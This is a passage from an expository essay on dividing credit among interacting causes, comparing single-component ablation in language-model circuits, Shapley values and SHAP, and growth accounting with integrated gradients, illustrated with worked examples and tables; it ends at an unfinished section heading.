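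The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits overall, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it difficult to show that their method is superior. Their theory predicts the tie, because one connection per OR gate is enough for faithfulness. The gradient method is an exception that also fits the theory. It finds no OR connections under noising, and adding denoising clearly improved its faithfulness.

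The labels are less reliable. The proportions of the three gates depend heavily on the discovery method. The step-by-step search found them in nearly equal numbers, while the other two methods found far fewer OR connections. The sorting also assumes that the noising and denoising circuits should be the same size. If the noising circuit is larger, some additive connections are labeled AND. So we can't use the counts to work out how much of GPT-2 small consists of AND gates. There is some sign that the labels reflect a real difference, though, because on the name task AND gates mostly join heads that do different jobs, while OR gates mostly join heads that do the same job.

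Three gates may also be too few. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that push the model towards the wrong name. These heads interact positively with the rest of the model, as AND inputs do, but for a different reason. They do more harm when restored to a corrupted run than when left in a clean run, where other heads partly counteract them.

### What a single removal does establish

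A defender of ablation can reply that none of these results is a mistake. Removing one component and leaving the rest in place measures what the model loses when only that component is missing, and for some purposes that is the right thing to measure. An engineer who wants to delete a single head to save computation needs to know this loss, and benefits if a backup keeps it small. Mueller agrees that the counterfactual view is adequate for neural networks as long as researchers interpret the results correctly.

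*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the effect of an ablation has a single correct value once a researcher has fixed the model, the texts and the intervention. A large effect doesn't guarantee that the mechanism resides in the ablated component, however, because several different mechanisms may fit the same results. In the paper's example, two nodes each copy an on-off input, and the output is on if either node is on. A circuit with only the first node reproduces the model's behaviour, and so do a circuit with only the second and a circuit with both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between the two nodes. But switching on either node while the input is off turns the output on, which shows that both belong in the circuit. This experiment is a form of denoising, and it stays within the counterfactual view.

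The other reply is that researchers can remove several causes at once. Removing both inputs of an OR gate shows their full joint effect, and for small groups a researcher can test every combination. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with groups of 12 neurons in three small language models, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, but the models switched to Simba when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. In one model, replacing the values of four neurons was enough to change the answer.

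Across the three models, the full group changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the answer alone. Testing only the whole group would not have shown this. Such alternatives were more common where the model favoured the right answer by only a small margin (13 of 15 cases) than where the margin was larger (4 of 13). How redundant the neurons look therefore depends partly on the size of that margin. Yavuz also chose the neurons largely for their individual effects, so the test probably missed neurons that matter only in combination.

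Testing every subset of components soon becomes impossible, because each additional component doubles the number of subsets. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Testing all 10,296 pairs is feasible, but it would miss an OR gate with three inputs, which stays on when any two are removed. Mueller argues against accepting such omissions, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the omissions would distort the overall picture.

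Several recent methods try to get the benefit of joint ablation with less computation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* first removes the heads already known to perform a task, then looks for other heads whose removal now does more damage than it did before. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of heads. The paper proves that no score based only on each component's behaviour in the intact model can always tell a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In GPT-2 small, the method ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that examines only the intact model. But it needs a known set of main heads to start from, and there may be none when two causes are active together and each masks the effect of removing the other.

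*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter standard for explanations. Any set of components that includes all the important ones must reproduce the model's output on a given input. Nobody can check every such set, so the method tests random ones and ones an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. These tests can expose two supposedly unimportant components that cancel each other out, which would go unnoticed if all the unimportant components were removed at once. But the explanation can still leave out a backup. At an OR gate, every set that contains the first input works, so the second can still pass as unimportant.

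Redundancy is not always present. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the entire circuit it had identified for the concept of animacy, then repeated the search on the rest of the model. The second search recovered almost nothing in all four models tested, although the paper notes that it might have missed a more diffuse backup.

Even an exact measurement of the effect of removing a set of components depends on which other components are present. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the published circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, which lowered the model's margin by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. Both figures correctly measure the effect of removing those 118 heads.

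## The view that credit should be shared fairly: the Shapley value

The effect of removing a component depends on which others are present, so one response is to measure the effect for every combination of the other components and average the results. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed an average of this kind in *A value for n-person games* (2009, first published in 1953). It has become the best-known rule for dividing a joint effect into shares that add up to the total.

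Imagine switching the causes from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and crediting each with the change that occurs at its turn. The Shapley value is the average of these credits over every possible order. Five times six has only two orders:

| | Credit to x | Credit to y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x raised first | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| y raised first | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| Average | 14 | 15 | 29 |

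In the rectangle, each input keeps the strip it adds alone and gets half of the 20-unit corner.

With more causes, it is quicker to group the orders by which causes come before a given one. That gives the usual formula:

credit for cause i = sum, over every set S of other causes, of weight(S) × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

weight(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!

n is the number of causes, |S| is the number in the set S, and n! (n factorial) is the number of ways to put n things in order. The bracketed term is what cause i adds to S. The weight is the fraction of all orders in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. With three causes, the weight is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and, when it comes second, 1/6 for each of the two causes that could come first.

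Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives an example with gloves. One player owns a right glove and two others own a left glove each. A pair is worth $1 and an odd glove is worth nothing. A left-glove owner completes a pair only by arriving second, after the owner of the right glove, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Each left-glove owner therefore gets a sixth of the dollar, and the right-glove owner gets two-thirds.

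The right glove does no more than a left one to make a pair, and it gets more only because it is scarce. That makes sense for Shapley's original purpose of working out what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. In another of his examples, a landlord owns a cornfield and the other players are peasants. If every peasant adds the same amount to the crop, the landlord gets half of it, however many peasants there are, because nobody can grow anything without the field. Mill's objection to treating rent as a measure of what land produces applies equally to using Shapley's formula to measure what causes did.

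### Why four axioms allow only one answer

Shapley did not rest the case for the formula on averaging. He proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of axioms. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four, which amount to the following:

- Adding up: the shares sum to the whole effect.
- Symmetry: two causes get equal shares if they add the same amount to every set of other causes.
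- Null player: a cause that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- Additivity: if an outcome is the sum of two others, each cause's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

The argument that these conditions determine the result starts with an outcome that equals c if every cause in some set is present and 0 otherwise. Causes outside the set never change the outcome, so they get no credit. Those inside it are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. The shares must sum to c, so each cause in a set of three gets c/3.

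Any other outcome is a sum of pieces like this. The piece for a single cause is whatever it adds alone. The piece for a pair or larger set is its joint effect minus the pieces of all the smaller sets inside it. Game theorists call these pieces Harsanyi dividends, and some researchers prefer to report them undivided. Five times six has a piece of 4 for x, a piece of 5 for y and a piece of 20 for the two together. Dividing each piece equally among its members and adding up the shares, as additivity requires, gives 4 + 10 = 14 for x and 5 + 10 = 15 for y. The method also works when a piece is negative. An OR has a piece of 1 for each cause and −1 for the pair, so each cause gets 1 − ½ = ½.

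Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, reached the same formula by replacing additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if a cause adds at least as much to every set of other causes in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first situation. Young's proof needs only the weaker assumption that a cause's share depends solely on what it adds to each set.

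### From sharing gains to explaining predictions

Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide gains or costs among people who cooperate. Statisticians adapted it to predictors in a regression by letting v(S) be R², the fraction of the variation in the data that a regression explains using only the predictors in S. A predictor's share is its average improvement to the fit, and computing it means fitting the regression again for every subset of predictors. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites work of this kind from 1987 and 2001.

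*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a single prediction among a model's input features. Here v(S) is the expected prediction given only the features in S. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so in practice SHAP fills the gaps with values from other data and averages the resulting predictions. The shares explain why this prediction differs from the model's average.

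Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature. They then proved that only Shapley values can do this while meeting three conditions. The numbers must add up to the prediction, missing features must get nothing, and the shares must satisfy a version of Young's monotonicity. This proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but Sarpong and Commey point out that it applies only once someone has chosen v. Two researchers who fill in missing features differently can each get the unique fair answer and still disagree. (How to fill them in is a dispute of its own.)

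Economists use the method on inequality, regressions and simulations of economic behaviour. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list many applications, including research on how far returns, savings, income and inheritances account for people's wealth. They recommend the method because the usual alternative, switching off one factor after another, gives results that depend on the order. In one of their examples, the outcome includes the product of two variables, and each variable gets half of that product. They warn against reading the shares as proportions of the total when some are negative.

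Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, splits a machine-learning model's predictions into Shapley shares and uses those shares as the variables in an ordinary regression. This lets an economist test statistically whether a variable matters without assuming what form its effect takes. The method can also include separate terms for interactions.

Bank forecasting shows why practitioners want a rule like this. American banks forecast their credit losses for the Federal Reserve's stress tests and for their own accounts. The loans, economic scenario, models, business assumptions and managers' adjustments may all change between forecasts. Analysts usually explain the difference with a "walk", replacing one input at a time and recording how much the forecast moves. The credit each input gets depends on the order of replacement, so Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing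 Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, propose averaging over every possible order. They report no results from actual forecasts.

### The cost of an exact answer

The formula uses the outcome of every combination of causes, and n causes have 2ⁿ combinations. The five groups of inputs to a bank forecast have 32. Two are the old and new forecasts, which leaves 30 extra runs. Twenty separate inputs would need more than a million runs. Some combinations may also be impossible to run, for example if a new model can't read last year's data. Mei and Lin recommend treating inputs that can't be separated in this way as a single cause.

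The usual shortcut is to sample orders at random. Each sampled order requires n − 1 extra runs, so a thousand orders of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads would take 143,000 runs, compared with about 2 × 10⁴³ for the exact calculation. The credits in every order sum to the whole effect, so their averages do too, however few orders are sampled. An exact total is therefore no evidence that the individual shares are accurate. Mei and Lin recommend sampling until the standard error of each share is small enough. They also suggest running each sampled order in reverse. If the causes interact only in pairs, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values, because each cause comes after any given partner in exactly one of the two.

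Kernel SHAP, another method from Lundberg and Lee, samples sets of causes instead of orders. It fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the outcome from which causes are present. If the sample includes every set, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. So the shares define the additive model that best fits the real outcomes under those weights. Even this model can fit poorly. For an AND of two causes, it predicts ½ when only one cause is present, but the true outcome is 0.

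### Shares for the parts of a network

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimate Shapley values for a network's internal parts by disabling many different combinations of them, a method they call multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. They applied it to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts", subnetworks that each process only some of the text. They tested the model on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities, and assigned each expert a share of the model's accuracy.

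They then removed experts in order of their arithmetic shares and tested the model on school maths problems, where the intact model's accuracy is about 65 percent. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14 percent, about as much as removing one high-ranked expert. Removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The ranking therefore carried over to problems not used to produce it. This is good evidence that the shares identify important parts, but weaker evidence for averaging over combinations, because a ranking based on removing each expert separately might have identified many of the same experts.

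A smaller experiment shows how training affects the shares. Dixit and colleagues trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, some with regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and some without. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest shares reduced the regularised networks to chance accuracy, but the others still got about half the digits right because their work was spread over more neurons.

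### What equal shares conceal

Defenders of the Shapley value say that it doesn't depend on an arbitrary order and that it accounts for the whole effect without counting any of it twice. In the Dallas case, ablation gives each of the two groups of signals full credit for "Austin". The Shapley value gives each group half the credit if the two form a simple AND. These properties are useful to a bank that has to account for every dollar of a change in its forecast.

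But the Shapley value hides how the causes work together. The table adds exclusive-or, in which the outcome is 1 when exactly one cause is present. A hallway light with a switch at each end works this way, since flipping one switch turns the light on and flipping both leaves it off.

| | AND | OR | Additive | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One cause | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
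| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss from removing one of two | 1 | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

The first three mechanisms produce the same shares, although removing a cause has a different effect in each. In the exclusive-or case, each cause adds 1 when it goes first and subtracts 1 when it goes second, so both average zero. The null player axiom guarantees that a cause with no influence gets zero, but a cause that does have influence can also get zero. If someone removed both switches from a diagram of the circuit because they had no credit, the diagram would no longer explain why the light turns on.

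Ten causes have 1,023 coalition values besides the baseline, and the Shapley value reduces them to ten numbers. Many different mechanisms therefore have the same Shapley values, and more computation wouldn't fix this. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows a related failure using a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some set of features that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any of them were removed. In some models, a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value.

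Any short summary loses information, which is harmless if readers know what is missing. As evidence that they often don't, Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists using SHAP misunderstood what its output represented but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use.

### Which axiom to blame

Critics attack the additivity axiom most often. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The axiom concerns the sum of two models, but a person who asks why a model refused a loan is asking about only that model. Additivity has a clear meaning for some systems, though. If a model adds up the outputs of many decision trees, a feature's share of the prediction should be the sum of its shares in the trees.

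Dropping additivity without replacing it would also allow some very crude rules. One gives nothing to null players and divides the whole effect equally among the other causes. Under that rule, five and six would each get 14.5, and so would any two inputs that simply added 1 and 28 to an output.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative about products. Suppose a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, and the baseline is the average prediction. If any input is unknown, the expected product is zero, so the entire product is a joint effect and every input gets an equal share. Inputs of 5 and 600 would get 1,500 each. Mill thought it meaningless to ask for shares in this situation.

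Young's theorem shows that people who reject additivity may still have to accept the Shapley value. The same formula follows if shares must add up to the total effect, symmetric causes must get equal shares, and a cause's share must depend only on what that cause adds. Whether shares need to add up is a separate dispute. If they do, the equal division of joint effects comes from symmetry. Without symmetry, crediting each cause with what it adds in one fixed order satisfies the other conditions, so (4, 25) is as acceptable as (14, 15).

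Symmetry is easy to defend when the causes are people. If two partners can earn something only together, and either can walk away from the deal, they have equal claims to what they earn. Inputs and neurons have no such claims, so the usual defence is that there is no reason to favour one over another. That is a sensible way to settle a division when one must be made, but it doesn't show that each cause produced half of the joint effect. Averaging over all orders avoids picking a single order, but it still requires a choice of weights, and the Shapley value weights every order equally.

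### Splitting one cause into two

Treating causes equally also requires deciding what counts as one cause. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a duplicate of one feature changes the shares of all of them, even if the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose the data in the five times six example record y twice, and either copy is enough to know y. In two of the six possible orders, x goes first and adds 4. In the other four, it follows at least one copy of y and adds 24. Its share therefore rises from 14 to 17⅓.

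Splitting y into two parts that are both needed has the opposite effect. If y is the product of one input that rises from 1 to 2 and another that rises from 1 to 3, the output is still 5 × 2 × 3 = 30.

| How y is represented | Share of x | Share of y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 14 | 15 | 29 |
| Two copies, either sufficient | 17⅓ | 5⅚ + 5⅚ = 11⅔ | 29 |
| Two factors, 2 and 3 | 12⅔ | 6⅔ + 9⅔ = 16⅓ | 29 |

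Nothing about x has changed, but x gets more credit than y in one version and less in the other two. The effect can be much larger. If two causes form an AND, each gets half the credit. Replacing the second with ten interchangeable copies raises the first cause's share to 10/11, while replacing it with ten parts that must all be present lowers it to 1/11. Shapley's glove example is the case with two interchangeable copies. In a neural network, a researcher can treat a layer, a head or a neuron as the unit, so a component's share can depend heavily on how finely the researcher divides the rest of the model.

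One remedy is to group related causes and keep each group together in every order. Game theorists call the result the Owen value. In both split versions of the example, putting the two parts of y in one group restores the shares of 14 for x and 15 for y. But somebody has to choose the groups, and the shares depend on that choice. Mei and Lin advise banks to choose the groups before looking at the results.

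### Putting causes before their effects

Frye and colleagues propose relaxing the symmetry axiom when one input is known to influence another. Their asymmetric Shapley values average over orders but give some more weight than others. The values credit root causes if they use only orders in which causes come before their effects, and immediate causes if they use only orders in which effects come first. Both versions satisfy the other three axioms. The software package *shapr* (*shapr*, 2025) can calculate asymmetric values from a partial causal order.

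Frye and colleagues tested the idea on a neural network that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Only one in 495 of the possible orders meets this condition. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn help to predict income. Both sets of values add up to the same total, but they measure different things, and a report that gave only the ordinary values could make the role of sex look minor.

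Causal order can also keep a duplicate from getting credit, but the duplicate may still change the other shares. If one copy of y causes the other, it always goes first and the later copy gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues write that the other shares then stay as they were before the duplicate was added, but that isn't true if every permitted order has equal weight. Three orders put the original y before its copy, and x goes first in only one of them, so x still gets 17⅓, with the extra credit coming from y.

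A more serious problem arises with complementary causes. In *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) measure credit by how much each variable reduces the variance in a prediction. In one example, the outcome is the product of two independent variables that each average zero. Knowing the first variable alone doesn't change the expected product, so it gets no credit and the second gets all of it. If the outcome is instead (2X₁ + 2X₂)², the variable that comes second gets three times as much credit as the one that comes first, although the two play identical roles.

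The first cause in the order gets all the credit in an OR and none in an AND, so going first helps redundant causes and hurts complementary ones. An order chosen to favour root causes can therefore favour the immediate causes instead. Kelen and colleagues conclude that the method is not always reliable for finding root causes. They recommend it for models that add up a separate function of each variable, for which they prove that it behaves well under certain conditions. These models avoid the problem because they leave out complementary effects.

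## The view that credit follows the path of change: growth accounting and integrated gradients

The Shapley value switches each cause on in a single jump and averages its contribution over hypothetical orders. In an economy, however, machines and hours of work grow together, a little each year, and statisticians record both. Growth accounting uses this history instead of hypothetical orders, crediting each input with what its increase added at the time. Integrated gradients applies the same calculation to neural networks, but along an invented path, because there is no recorded history to use.

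### How growth accounting works

Economists begin with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. A common one is

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is hours of labour, and A is productivity, which scales the output of every combination of capital and labour. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a small change in a logarithm is a percentage change, so

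growth of Y = growth of A + a × growth of K + (1 − a) × growth of L

Suppose a is 1/3, output and capital both grow by 3 percent, and hours grow by 1.5 percent. Capital and labour each get credit for one percentage point of the growth, and the remaining point goes to productivity.

Nobody can observe A or a directly, but the economist Robert Solow showed in 1957 how to calculate both from ordinary national statistics. Under the formula above, one more unit of capital adds a × Y/K to output. If competition makes firms pay that amount for every unit, all K units earn a × Y, so a is capital's share of national income. Subtracting the weighted growth of the inputs from the growth of output leaves the growth of A, which economists call the Solow residual or total factor productivity. Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, stresses that the method works even if nobody knows the exact formula. It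 needs only the amount that a little more of each input would add to output at the point the economy has reached, and prices show that amount.

Solow's method does require capital and labour to be paid competitively. If firms have enough market power to charge more than their costs, income shares no longer measure what the inputs add, and Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, sees no way round this within the method. The usual version also assumes constant returns, so that doubling both inputs doubles output. By Euler's theorem, payments to capital and labour then use up the whole product, so economists can treat everything not paid as wages as capital's income. Hulten points out that the residual doesn't strictly require constant returns if economists have a separate measure of what capital earns. The method also requires better technology to raise the output of every combination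 of inputs by the same proportion.

Mill's objection that prices reflect scarcity is weaker against growth accounting. Growth accountants can accept it, because they use a price only to estimate what one more unit would add. Air is free because one more cubic metre would add nothing to a farm's output, even though the farm would produce nothing without air.

But how much an owner can charge still affects the result. Rosenberg and Stern (2012), in *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, give the example of an invention. If the inventor patents it and sells it at a premium as part of a machine, statisticians record a more valuable stock of capital. If everyone can copy it for free, statisticians record the same gain as technical change.

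### How little capital explained

The first results surprised economists. In *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, Abramovitz (1993) recalls a calculation he made in the 1950s for about eight decades of American growth after the Civil War. Growth in capital and labour per person accounted for only 10 percent of the growth in output per person, leaving 90 percent unexplained by these inputs. For output per hour of work, the figures were 20 and 80 percent. Solow, using data for 1909 to 1949, credited capital with about an eighth of the growth in output per hour.

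Solow called the remainder "technical change", but he used the term for any shift in the production function. Abramovitz called it "some sort of measure of ignorance". The remainder included the effects of education, research, larger markets and the movement of workers out of farming, as well as errors in the data. Later accounts estimated some of these separately. In Edward Denison's figures for 1929 to 1982, a simple calculation leaves 83 percent of the growth in output per hour unexplained. Denison reduced this to 44 percent by estimating the effects of education, scale and the shift out of low-productivity work.

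The remainder is still large in modern accounts. Callaghan (2022), in *Growth accounting, development accounting and cross-country growth regressions*, cites figures showing that output per hour in the American private sector grew by 2.6 percent a year from 1948 to 2010. Capital contributed 1.0 point of this, changes in the workforce 0.2 and the remainder 1.4. The size of the remainder depends on what economists count as capital. Hulten reports that when he and two colleagues included research, brands and other intangible investments, the remainder for 1995 to 2003 fell from 1.42 to 1.08 percent a year.

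### Following a path in small steps

Growth accounting assigns credits that add up to the whole effect even when inputs interact. In the five times six example, it divides the rise of x from 1 to 5 and of y from 1 to 6 into the same number of equal steps. At each step, it credits x with the gain from its own small increase while y is held fixed, and does the same for y. This leaves out only the interaction within each step, and the total left out shrinks toward zero as the steps get smaller.

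| Number of steps | Credit to x | Credit to y | Interaction left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 13 | 14 | 2 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 14.9 | 0.2 |
| Without limit | 14 | 15 | 0 |

With ten steps, each step's interaction is a hundredth of the original 20, so the ten interactions add up to 2. The joint effect is still counted, because as y grows, each further increase in x adds a longer strip to the rectangle, and x gets credit for the whole strip.

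The result depends on the path the two inputs take as they rise. On a graph with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the path runs from one corner of the disputed area to the opposite corner. The part of that area below the path is credited to x, and the part above it to y.

| Path | Credit to x | Credit to y |
|---|---|---|
| x rises first, then y | 4 | 25 |
| Both rise at constant percentage rates | 13.7 | 15.3 |
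| Both rise in a straight line | 14 | 15 |
| y rises first, then x | 24 | 5 |

On the constant-rate path, x is 5^t and y is 6^t as t goes from 0 to 1. At every moment, x supplies the same fraction of the increase in output, log 5 ÷ log 30, or about 47 percent. If both inputs can only rise, x can get any credit from 4 to 24, depending on the path. This is the same range that Weitze found defensible.

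Economists call the continuous version of growth accounting a Divisia index. It multiplies each input's growth at every moment by its income share at that moment and adds up the results over time. Official data come once a year, so statisticians approximate the index by averaging each input's share at the beginning and end of the period. Hulten explains that Erwin Diewert showed the approximation is exact for one flexible family of production functions.

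Measuring growth in percentages removes some of the dependence on the path. In the formula with exponents a and 1 − a, income shares are constant, so capital's total credit depends only on its total growth. The same is true of five times six if both inputs have a share of 1, so every path gives the 47 to 53 split that comes from taking logarithms.

For other production functions, shares change as inputs grow. Hulten shows that the index is path independent only if a suitable production function underlies it, and that Solow's conditions supply one. Under those conditions, the division of growth between productivity and the combined inputs doesn't depend on the path. The division between capital and labour still can, because two economies could start and finish with the same inputs but have different income shares along the way.

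An economist can reply that only one of those routes happened. Capital and labour grew year by year, and each year's prices show what a little more of either was worth at the time. This answer works well for explaining how growth unfolded, and it avoids both the arbitrary order of a bank's forecast walk and the imaginary orders of the Shapley value. It works less well for estimating what would have happened with less capital, because that economy would have followed a different path.

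### The same construction in a neural network

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, uses a straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

credit for an input = (actual value − baseline value) × average slope along the line

The slope, or gradient, is how fast the output changes as that input alone increases. In five times six, the slope for x is the current value of y, which averages 3.5 along the line. Since x rises by 4, its credit is 4 × 3.5 = 14. The slope for y is the current value of x, which averages 3. Since y rises by 5, its credit is 5 × 3 = 15.

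The Divisia index used in growth accounting does the same calculation as integrated gradients, except that it measures each small gain as a percentage of output at the time instead of in units of output. This is because an input's income share times its growth rate equals the slope of output with respect to that input times the input's increase, divided by current output. Economists have to infer the slopes from prices, but researchers with access to a network can compute them directly, usually at a few dozen or a few hundred points on the line.

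The slope at the end of the line is quicker to compute, but it can be zero for an important input. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2, the slope is zero, even though the input produced the whole output. The average slope from 0 to 2 is ½, and multiplying it by the change in the input, 2, gives the correct effect of 1.

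Integrated gradients is also closely related to the Shapley value. If we cut the rise in each input into a thousand tiny increases, shuffle them all together, and credit each with what it adds, then almost every random order stays near the straight line, because about half of the increases in x and half of those in y will have occurred by the halfway point, and similarly at other points. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed this version of the value in the 1970s for games with a continuum of players, and economists have used it to set prices for services that share costs. The price of each service is the average cost of one more unit of it as all services expand in proportion from zero to their actual levels.

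The two methods give the same answer for five times six because the product is linear in each input when the other is fixed. They can differ for curved functions. Suppose the output is x × y², and both inputs rise from 0 to 1. Raising only one input leaves the output at 0, so the Shapley value gives each input half the credit. Following the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives x a third and y two-thirds, because the output is more sensitive to y along that line.

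*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) uses this difference to divide interactions between features. It compares a case, such as a rejected loan application, with a changed version that the model would accept, and divides each feature's change into small steps. With one step per feature, the result is the ordinary Shapley value. For smooth models, the shares approach those of integrated gradients as the steps get smaller. Unlike an equal split, the finer version can distinguish a feature that contributes to an interaction early from one that contributes only after the others have changed.

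### Pictures and prompts have no history

The straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through dimmer copies of the photograph. The camera didn't produce those copies while taking the picture, and the network didn't process them while computing its answer. Another path could just as well sharpen a blurred copy or reveal the picture from top to bottom. Each path gives shares that add up to the change in the network's output along it, and no actual sequence of events gives a reason to prefer one path over the others.

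The straight line and the constant-rate path both treat interchangeable inputs alike, since two inputs with the same starting and final values rise together along either path. This symmetry is the usual defence of the straight line, but it gives no reason to prefer it to the constant-rate path. Symmetry also can't replace the historical record, which makes the path in growth accounting more than a convention.

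Prompts raise a further difficulty for integrated gradients. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the method can move gradually from a baseline embedding to the one for "Dallas". The model can compute an output for the points in between, but these generally don't correspond to any word, so the slopes there describe its behaviour on inputs that no user could type.

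Belahcen and Mussard meet the same problem with categorical features, where a value halfway between two categories may be invalid. They replace the model's output at such a point with a weighted mixture of its outputs for the two valid categories, so the model is run only on valid categories. But if every feature is categorical, each interaction grows in the same way for all its members, and taking finer steps still divides it equally among them, as the Shapley value does.

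A neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, do have a history, because training changes them in thousands of small recorded steps. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) followed that path and credited each weight with its part of the fall in the network's error. They found that only slightly more than half of the weights helped at any given step. This is growth accounting in the full sense, but it explains how the network learned, not why it gave a particular answer.

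### When one cause brings about another

A real path shows that two causes grew together, and it doesn't show whether one made the other grow. In the standard theory of growth, better technology leads to more investment. Suppose capital's share is 1/3, productivity grows by 1 percent a year, and people invest a constant fraction of output. In the long run, capital and output grow at the same rate, so for each worker

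growth of output = 1 + 1/3 × growth of output

The solution is 1.5 percent a year. Growth accounting credits productivity with 1 point, or two-thirds, and gives capital the other third.

Without productivity growth, doubling the capital per worker raises output by only about 26 percent, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26, but it doubles the amount of equipment that wears out. Eventually all investment goes to replacing old equipment, and output per worker stops growing.

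| | Long-run growth of output per worker | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 1.5% | |
| Productivity stops growing | 0% | 1.5 points |
| Capital per worker stops growing | 1.0% | 0.5 points |

Under the but-for test, technology gets credit for all 1.5 points and capital for half a point, a total of 2. Half a point is counted twice because that part of technology's effect passes through capital. The overlap doesn't come from an interaction in the production function, which is additive in growth rates.

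Hulten gives the accountants' reply, which is to divide the residual by labour's share of income (1 ÷ 2/3 = 1.5 percent) and so credit productivity with the investment it brings about. This version, which goes back to the economist Roy Harrod, measures technology's full long-run effect on output, while the ordinary residual measures how much technology raised output from given inputs. An economist can report either, provided readers know which effect it measures.

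That repair is right only if influence runs from technology to capital. It may also run the other way, for example if firms learn from using new machines and other firms copy what they learn. Suppose the workforce is constant, productivity grows by 0.7 percent a year on its own, and every 1 percent of growth in capital adds another 0.2 percent to productivity. Output and capital then both grow by 1.5 percent a year, and the residual is 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1 percent. The growth account is identical to the earlier one, so it can't distinguish the two economies by itself. But freezing capital would now leave growth of only 0.7 percent, because part of the residual came from investment.

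Both problems have historical examples. Abramovitz gives these figures for the growth of American output per hour, in percent a year, based partly on his work with the economic historian Paul David.

| Period | Growth | Credited to capital per hour | Capital's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1855 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 52% |
| 1855–1890 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 66% |
| 1890–1927 | 2.01 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 1929–1966 | 2.67 | 0.56 | 21% |

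Taken literally, the table implies that technology mattered little in the age of railways and steam. Abramovitz thinks it more likely that the new methods of the nineteenth century required a great deal of equipment, so technology created the demand for capital and capital got the credit. He argues that new methods in the twentieth century depended more on education and research, which then received more of the credit. His explanation rests on historical evidence about what the new methods required, and the accounts don't contain that evidence.

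Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, point out that most technological improvements come built into new equipment, so firms have to invest to benefit from them. In their figures, the standard residual slows so sharply after 1973 that technical progress seems almost to have stopped, even though personal computers, mobile phones and the internet arrived in those years. But the price of equipment relative to consumer goods fell by about 4 percent a year after the Second World War, which they take as a measure of progress in making equipment. Counting better machines as more capital makes the slowdown in the residual even larger, and they suggest that firms were spending heavily on learning to use the new machines, which the statistics didn't record as investment.

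### Nelson's objection to dividing the credit

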